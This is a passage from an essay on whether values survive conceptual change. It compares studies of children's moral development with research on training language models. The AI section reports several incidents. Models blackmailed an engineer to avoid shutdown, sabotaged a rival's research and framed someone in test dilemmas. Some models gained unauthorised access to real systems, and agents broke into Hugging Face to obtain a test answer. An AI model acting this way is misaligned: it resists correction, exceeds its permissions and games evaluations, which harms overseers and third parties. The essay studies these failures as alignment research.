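The same project tested whether children become more like the adults around them as they grow up. It included 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. After the neutral video, 54 per cent of the American adults shared, compared with 20 per cent among the Shuar of Ecuador and the Hadza foragers of Tanzania. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about eight, and the resemblance was reliable from about ten. Their choices also came to match local adults' opinions about which video was more correct. The data can't show whether children were following what adults did or what adults approved of.

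The pattern had exceptions. Older children in Pune, India, and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu shared less often than adults did. Adults in both places were divided about which video was more correct, and children may struggle to learn a standard that adults don't agree on.

An earlier study, *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013), tested whether people would give food to a partner, both when they had to give up some of their own and when they didn't. It included 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, and 120 adults in five of them. When giving required no sacrifice, children became more likely to give with age, and the societies differed little. When children had to give up a piece of food, those in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood. The societies then diverged, as children moved towards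 the behaviour of adults in their own society.

Local teaching is a plausible cause of this divergence, but neither study followed the same children over time or measured what adults taught them. Children may also have learned by watching others, or responded to the same local conditions as their parents. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes a related experiment in Germany, in which children aged six to nine shared more often when told to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished. The children evidently knew the norm already and only needed a reminder to follow it.

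If teaching does explain the divergence, it preserves the community's values by passing them on to each new generation, not the values that children start with. A generous five-year-old who grows up among adults who seldom share with strangers will probably become less generous. If a child's values already match those of the adults around her, the same process will look like persistence.

### Inferring values from examples

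Children rarely hear how much weight adults give to each of their principles. They mostly see particular decisions, such as a mother lending money to her sister but not to a neighbour. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a mathematical model of how a child could get from such examples to values of her own. In simplified form, the value that she gives to another person's welfare is

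a = b + w·f

f lists how the person is related to her, w gives the weight she puts on each relationship, and b is any special attachment to that individual. The relationships are being kin, belonging to the same group, having exchanged favours, belonging to a wider circle of people who cooperate, and being a person. A sixth principle sets how much she values herself. If she gives kin a weight of 0.4, her group 0.2 and everyone 0.1, her grandmother is worth 0.7 to her and a stranger from another group 0.1, before any special attachment.

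The child learns other people's weights by working out which weights would make their choices likely. She also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so watching one tells her something about the rest. In a simulated society of 20 people, learners soon estimated the weights of their relatives and their own group accurately, but remained unsure about the other group, whose decisions they rarely saw. The published results start at 500 observed decisions, so the learners had a lot of evidence by then.

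The child then brings her own weights closer to those of the people she values. For each principle, she looks for the weight w that minimizes the sum of a(w − w*)² over these people, where w* is a person's weight and a is how much she values that person. Suppose her mother gives a weight of 0.6 to everyone's welfare, her uncle gives it 0.2, and she values her mother three times as much as her uncle. The minimizing weight is (3 × 0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5. With her new weights, she may come to value more people, whose weights she then also takes into account. In the simulations, learners with a very strong attachment to a caregiver adopted the caregiver's values, while others ended up closer to their group's average.

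Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think correction could work the same way. A punishment reveals something about the values of whoever gives it, so a child might change her own values after a telling-off from someone she loves but not after one from a stranger.

She also tries to make her principles fit her attachments. If she becomes close friends with a boy from another group, he matters more to her than he should under her principles. She can reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to everyone's welfare, which makes strangers matter more too. She could also count him as one of her own group, or care less about him.

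The researchers ran the model only on simulated learners. Its six principles never change, so it describes a child whose weights change while her concepts stay fixed, the reverse of the problem here. But it suggests how teaching could help when concepts do change. When the girl's idea of *active* split into *living* and *moves by itself*, her past affection for the dog didn't determine how to divide the old weight of 4 between the two. If her mother protects seedlings but kicks the vacuum cleaner aside, the girl can infer that her mother cares about living things and put the whole weight on *living*.

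### Foster care in Bucharest

Researchers can't ethically deprive children of adult attention, but many children in Romanian institutions already had very little. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 of these children and randomly assigned half to high-quality foster care, at an average age of 22 months. The rest received the usual care. In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) measured how little guilt and concern for others 95 of the children showed at about age 12.75, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution.

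The children from institutions had more callous-unemotional traits than the comparison group. Among boys, those assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits than those assigned to usual care. The researchers report no similar benefit for girls.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that care affects boys' later concern for others. It is much weaker evidence about teaching, because foster care changed nearly everything in a child's life. The benefit for boys seemed to depend on how caregivers responded to a child's distress, not on how warm they were. A foster mother who comes when a boy cries may teach him by example that distress deserves a response. She may also spare him the need to suppress his feelings. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, describe children who learn to "switch off" their emotions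 after neglect or abuse, and such children could have kept some concern without showing it. Byrnes could also argue that a neglected child sees too few friendly faces to connect his innate reactions with other people.

The trial's timing also limits the evidence. The children entered foster care at about two, before they could have understood false beliefs or begun to build a vitalist biology. The trial suggests that concern for others needs support early in life, but it doesn't suggest that adults have to support it again whenever a concept changes.

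### Concern without much teaching

Some concern for others appears before adults have had much chance to teach it. *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* reports that babies first help others between 8 and 11 months, when they begin to move about by themselves, and first comfort others at about two years. According to *Thinking of me*, infants who have just turned one will pick up something an adult has dropped whether or not anyone praises or encourages them, even if they have to leave a game to do it. This is evidence that adults don't create such concern from nothing, but it doesn't show that the concern can last without them. Sharing that meant giving something up declined before middle childhood in all six societies that House and colleagues studied in 2013.

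Children who give up meat although their parents eat it are a harder case for the hypothesis. In *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, Hussar and Harris interviewed 16 of them, along with 16 vegetarian children from vegetarian families and 16 children who ate meat. All 16 who had chosen vegetarianism themselves mentioned the death or suffering of animals in explaining why. Only seven of the children from vegetarian families did so. None of the meat-eaters did when asked about a meat they avoided; they talked about taste and health. In a second study with 55 children, those who had chosen vegetarianism said it would be "very bad" for them to eat meat. They apparently held a value that their parents were not regularly reinforcing.

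But these children told the researchers that other people, particularly other children, had brought the issue to their attention, and that they hadn't seen how farmers raise and slaughter animals. Hussar and Harris also found participants through families who knew one another, so some of the children may have had vegetarian friends. In the terms of the Kleiman-Weiner model, what they heard from friends, combined with an attachment to animals, may have led them to change their principles to fit that attachment. Such children are also unusual, since most children in meat-eating societies seem to accept eating meat by adulthood, as the teaching hypothesis predicts.

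Preschoolers can also disagree with authority about harm. According to Hussar and Harris, when they say that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, they give the victim's suffering as the reason. If adults supplied the whole value, removing their rule should have removed the objection. A child who says this might still obey a teacher who told her to hit someone, so her answer is evidence about her judgement more than her behaviour. She may also have learned about the victim's suffering from adults who used induction, but she now has a reason that doesn't depend on anyone repeating the rule.

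### A learner without a teacher

Teaching helps children through conceptual change partly because adults already have the concepts that children are moving towards. A father who explains that someone feels betrayed, for example, already understands that people can hold false beliefs. An AI system whose concepts went beyond those of its overseers would have no such teacher. In the Kleiman-Weiner model, the learner compares the weight she gives each principle with the weight an adult gives it. If an AI system valued things by a feature that no person had thought of, it would have no human weight to compare with its own.

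People could still correct the system's decisions in particular cases. The youngest children in Villarroel's study objected to carving a tree, though many of them did not yet know that trees are alive. Overseers could likewise object to a harm without understanding the system's description of it, but they would have to recognise that something was wrong. A two-year-old who sees a woman come home smiling, unaware that her dog has run away, cannot feel sorry for her. Overseers might also miss a harm that only the system's new concepts could reveal.

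Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, like Armstrong, suggest that a machine could ask people about ambiguous cases. The answers would be useful only if people understood the questions.

The system could try to teach its overseers its new concepts. Carey points out that psychologists can learn a young child's concepts and explain them to other adults, so people can learn even concepts that don't translate into their own. But children take years to build a new theory of biology, and a system might revise its concepts much faster than people could follow. The overseers would also depend on the system to understand what they were trying to correct.

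Other AI systems might make better teachers. Unlike an older child teaching a younger one, each system could be slightly less advanced than the one it corrected, with people supervising the first in the chain. Small losses could add up, however. If each system passed on 95 per cent of what people had intended and nobody repaired the loss, only about 60 per cent would be left after ten steps. Systems that had acquired the new concepts could correct one another more directly, but they might share the same mistake, particularly if they had similar training. In the Kleiman-Weiner model, learners who align with one another spread and average the values they already have, so a group of systems could agree closely on something that no person wanted. Systems with different training would be more useful because their disagreements could show people where to look for mistakes.

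A learner may not always need a more advanced teacher. Humanity as a whole never had one, yet attitudes to race, women's rights and same-sex marriage have changed greatly in some societies. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute some of this change to people adjusting their principles to fit their attachments. In one simulation, everyone started out caring mainly about their relatives and their own group. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to somebody chosen at random, concern for people in general became dominant within three generations. When only one in twenty did, almost nothing changed. Attachments also had little or no effect when learners didn't try to make their principles consistent.

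An AI system might extend its values to new cases in this way without anyone showing it how, but it would need to already care about particular people and to mind when its principles conflicted with that care. The direction of change would depend on its attachments. When the simulated learners began with impartial values and came to hate a member of their own group, the same search for consistency narrowed their concern to relatives and people they had exchanged favours with.

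## What the human case shows about trained AI systems

A child starts to care about people years before she understands false beliefs or builds a theory of biology, whereas a language model learns most of its concepts before its developers try to give it values. It learns these concepts in pretraining, where it is trained to predict how passages continue across an enormous amount of text. Developers usually try to give it values afterwards, in post-training, when they train it on example conversations and on judgements of its answers.

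### Concepts before values

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained each of their small language models on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before post-training, which began with about 4 billion tokens of conversations. Only 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations were about safety. The models had therefore been through about 99 per cent of their training data before anyone trained them to refuse harmful requests.

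The order isn't completely reversed, because pretraining text is full of people who care about one another. But a pretrained model can continue a cruel character's speech as readily as a kind one's. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining documents, and that what it learns from conversations is mostly how to use that knowledge.

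Eliza's sadness about her grandfather began when she had a concept of death that she would later replace. A model that learns to value fairness in post-training already has concepts of exact number, merit and law, so its value doesn't have to survive the conceptual changes that a child's does. This makes the value easier to preserve, but it also makes children a poorer guide to models. The model's value would have to survive such changes only if the model later built concepts missing from its pretraining.

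Tice and colleagues also tested whether training on examples of good behaviour has to come early. They used other models to write millions of documents in which an AI could misbehave, for instance by deceiving people or avoiding being shut down, but does the right thing. They trained one model on these documents throughout pretraining, and another on about a tenth as many, all in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. After identical post-training, the first model chose the misaligned option on 13 per cent of the test questions and the second on 15 per cent. The late training worked almost as well, although the model already had most of its concepts by then. However, the test was simple, with two possible answers to each question, and the researchers trained each model only once.

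### Whether a model's concepts keep changing

Most of what a model learns after pretraining looks like belief revision. For example, Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. The constitution is new information for the model, but the documents can explain it with concepts the model already has, such as honesty. A model can also learn about an unfamiliar theory from a conversation, but this doesn't normally change the network, so what it learned doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

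Intensive training on hard problems is a more likely source of new concepts. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI systems are beginning to push the boundaries of science. In a passage that appears in Reece's *Alignment and distrust* (2026), he warns that smarter machines work on "higher-level concepts" and may fail to carry the values from their training into new situations. But a higher-level concept needn't replace an earlier one. A chess player who learns to recognise a weak pawn structure still has the concept of a pawn, so this is enrichment. To show conceptual change in Carey's sense, researchers would have to find that a model had stopped using an earlier concept and could now draw distinctions it couldn't express before. None of the experiments described below tested for this.

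Concepts may differ more between one model and its successor. But developers usually train the successor's values again, so if it behaves well, it has relearned those values rather than kept them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This shows that a training method can transfer to a larger model, but not that a value survives when a model grows.

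### Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues later tried to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on three dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

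| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Unethical choices (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15 |
| Refusing, with ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3 |
| Refusing, with ethical reasons | 85 | about 1 |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The advice was much less like the test than the refusals were, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet training on advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like the test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, while training on dilemmas like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour there.

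Armstrong's well-behaved girl shows why this could happen. A model that refuses to misbehave in ten thousand similar dilemmas may have learned not to harm people, or only to be careful when an email offers it a way to avoid shutdown, because the examples fit both lessons. Varied advice that includes reasons rules out more of the narrow lessons. The quality of the reasons mattered too. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent. But the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

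Another result suggests that some of Claude's good behaviour depends on its idea of itself. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If a model behaves well partly because it thinks of itself as Claude, a discovery like the one Turner imagined for his robot could make it behave worse even if its concepts of harm and honesty stayed the same.

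Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less hopeful. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In recent incidents, Anthropic's models gained access to real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The success of advice in Kutasov's tests therefore shows that training can carry over to distant situations, but not that it usually does.

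Pachocki has similar doubts about OpenAI's models, according to *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了* on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. He thinks rewarding good behaviour works only in situations the training covers, and relying on the goodness a model picked up in pretraining fails under intense training on hard problems. In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answer to a test problem. They followed a principle against manipulating people but violated others.

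These results test new situations, not new concepts. In the model of the girl and her dog, where V(x) = w·φ(x), a new situation is a new x. The blackmail test gives Claude an unfamiliar x that it can still describe with the features φ it had in training. A change of concepts replaces φ, and w may then no longer apply to any x, even a familiar one. A model could therefore pass every test of new situations and still fail a test of new concepts.

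### Values under further training

Researchers have also followed models through further training, which is more like following a child over time. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions expressed by four small Llama and Qwen models on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions five times, and another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

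Training on example conversations changed these opinions quickly. One Llama model's neutrality on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of this training. The researchers then used two standard datasets to train the models to prefer some answers over others. They report that this had little effect, but one method raised a model's support on climate change by 27 points.

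Bhatia and colleagues suspected that opinions had mostly lasted because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express the same values, so they made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with one method raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. Another method hardly changed the model's opinions, because it penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. So the opinions lasted when the training data didn't favour different ones or when the training method limited change. This is some evidence of retention, but the model may just be imitating the example conversations when it gives an opinion on immigration, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test whether any of its concepts changed.

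Training a model on examples that oppose its post-training can undo that post-training quickly. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the most examples in the first round behaved best at first but deteriorated fastest in the second, before the decline levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues conclude that models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour.

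They compare a model to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their theory, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

|D| is the amount of data in a dataset, and Δ is how much further a disturbance moves the model from that data, in the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc also used. In Tice's models, the pretraining data was nearly 140 times the size of the example conversations. A disturbance would therefore move such a model nearly 140 times as far from the conversations as from the pretraining text. The derivation relies on idealised assumptions about the data, so the number is only an illustration. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the theory, suggests that the examples most unlike what the trained model would say do the most to bring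 the old behaviour back.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved models at three stages of training and trained each to imitate another. Imitating an earlier stage was easier than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. This fits their theory, but a later model has also been through the earlier model's training, which may make the earlier answers easier to imitate.

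If a learner falls back on what it learned first, the order of learning matters. The Alzheimer's patients seemed to return to a childhood idea of life, and a person who lost later moral teaching might still have a toddler's concern for others. A model would return to the habits it learned from its pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous machines. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why Claude blackmailed people in tests that its safety training hadn't covered.

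Developers can change what the model falls back on. Before post-training, Tice's model without extra documents chose the misaligned option on 45 per cent of questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained throughout on documents about good AIs. After identical post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it could have restored a value that was fading. The effects of early training don't always last. Tice's model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AIs began worse than the ordinary model but ended up better after post-training.

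### Splitting a model's concept

Researchers could adapt the experiment on counting and sharing to a model. They would teach it a value, then split the concept the value depends on, without rewarding the value again.

Researchers could train a small model from scratch, since an ordinary language model already has most of the concepts they could teach it. The training text would describe an invented world that contains jars of a substance called lum. It would treat "more lum" as a single idea, sometimes meaning the total amount in a jar and sometimes its strength, much as the Florentine experimenters had a single idea of heat and temperature. The researchers would then reward the model for rescuing the jar with more lum when there is a fire. In every example, that jar would have both the larger amount and the greater strength.

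Next, they would randomly assign copies of the model to two groups. One group would read about a new theory that separates amount from strength and has no use for the old idea of "more lum". The other would read the same amount of text with new facts about the jars but no new theory. Neither text would mention rescuing jars or what anyone should want.

The researchers would have to check that the concept had really changed, which a five-minute counting lesson couldn't ensure. A model that has made the distinction should work out, for example, that pouring two identical jars together doubles the amount of lum but leaves its strength the same. They could then ask which jars it would rescue:

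| Jar | Volume (litres) | Strength | Total lum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 50 |

A model that still values lum in either sense should rescue C rather than A. If it does this as reliably as before, its value has persisted, and its choice between A and B shows whether it now mainly values amount or strength. If it chooses between A and C at random, the researchers could resume rewarding it and count how many examples it needs to recover. Suppose it first learned the value from 1,000 examples. If it recovers after 100, much of the value was probably still there, but if it needs another 1,000, it has relearned the value from scratch. If it prefers C only when the question uses the old wording, it still uses the old concept alongside the new one.

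The second group is needed because Ji's results suggest that further training alone can weaken a value. A loss of the value would be evidence that the change of concept was responsible only if it were larger in the models that learned the new theory than in the second group.

The same design could test the rival explanations of why children's values last. Some models could learn to value the jars under several descriptions, such as colour, owner and lum, which should protect the value if Pope is right. Others could receive occasional rewards while learning the theory, as children do. The researchers could also vary the order of learning by rewarding some models before they had read much about lum and others afterwards.

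A small model's choices about jars might be weak evidence about a large model's concern for people. It would also be harder to confirm that a large model's concept had changed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers might have to look for the change in the network's internal activity rather than in its written reasoning.

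### Which premises transfer

The argument from human development assumes that children's ontologies change deeply. The evidence for this is good for concepts of life and number, and more disputed for concepts of minds and morality. A language model's concepts must also change enormously during pretraining, but mostly before it has any trained values to lose, and there is little evidence yet of deep change afterwards. The assumption of deep change may apply better to future systems that keep learning, or that make discoveries requiring concepts nobody has had before.

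The premise that values survive such changes has weaker support, even for children. Concern for people and objections to harming plants seem to last, but neither seems to depend much on the concepts that change. Fair sharing is a better example, though no study has ruled out the influence of adults. In models, only some trained behaviour lasts through further training, and no study has yet shown a value surviving a demonstrated change in the concepts it depended on.

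The claim about what causes children's values to survive is the one that applies least well to trained AI systems. Children keep their innate rewards and have adults to correct them, whereas a released model usually learns from neither rewards nor correction. Pope's proposal, that values last because they are attached to many overlapping concepts, has the best chance of applying to both children and models, since a language model can describe the same thing in many ways. But training doesn't automatically attach values this broadly. After Claude was trained on ten thousand similar dilemmas, its good behaviour still seemed to depend on narrow features of those dilemmas.

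The weak version of the argument needs only one clear case, so it doesn't matter whether machines learn the way children do. The evidence from children makes such a case plausible, though none of the studies has documented one from beginning to end.

Childhood supports the strong version of the claim, that learners keep their values by default, only if the causes of stability in children also operate in AI systems. The most likely causes are largely missing from a released model, so childhood gives the strong version little support. Experiments on models don't support it either, since small differences in training determined whether good behaviour spread or lasted. Defending it would require evidence about artificial networks, which is mostly what Pope uses.

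In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) questions how relevant the comparison with people is. He argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, a model's values needn't survive every change in its concepts the way a person's might, provided it still behaves safely when a failure would be disastrous. But developers would have to recheck its behaviour after its concepts changed, because a model that reliably avoided a harm under its old concepts might not recognise the same harm under its new ones.
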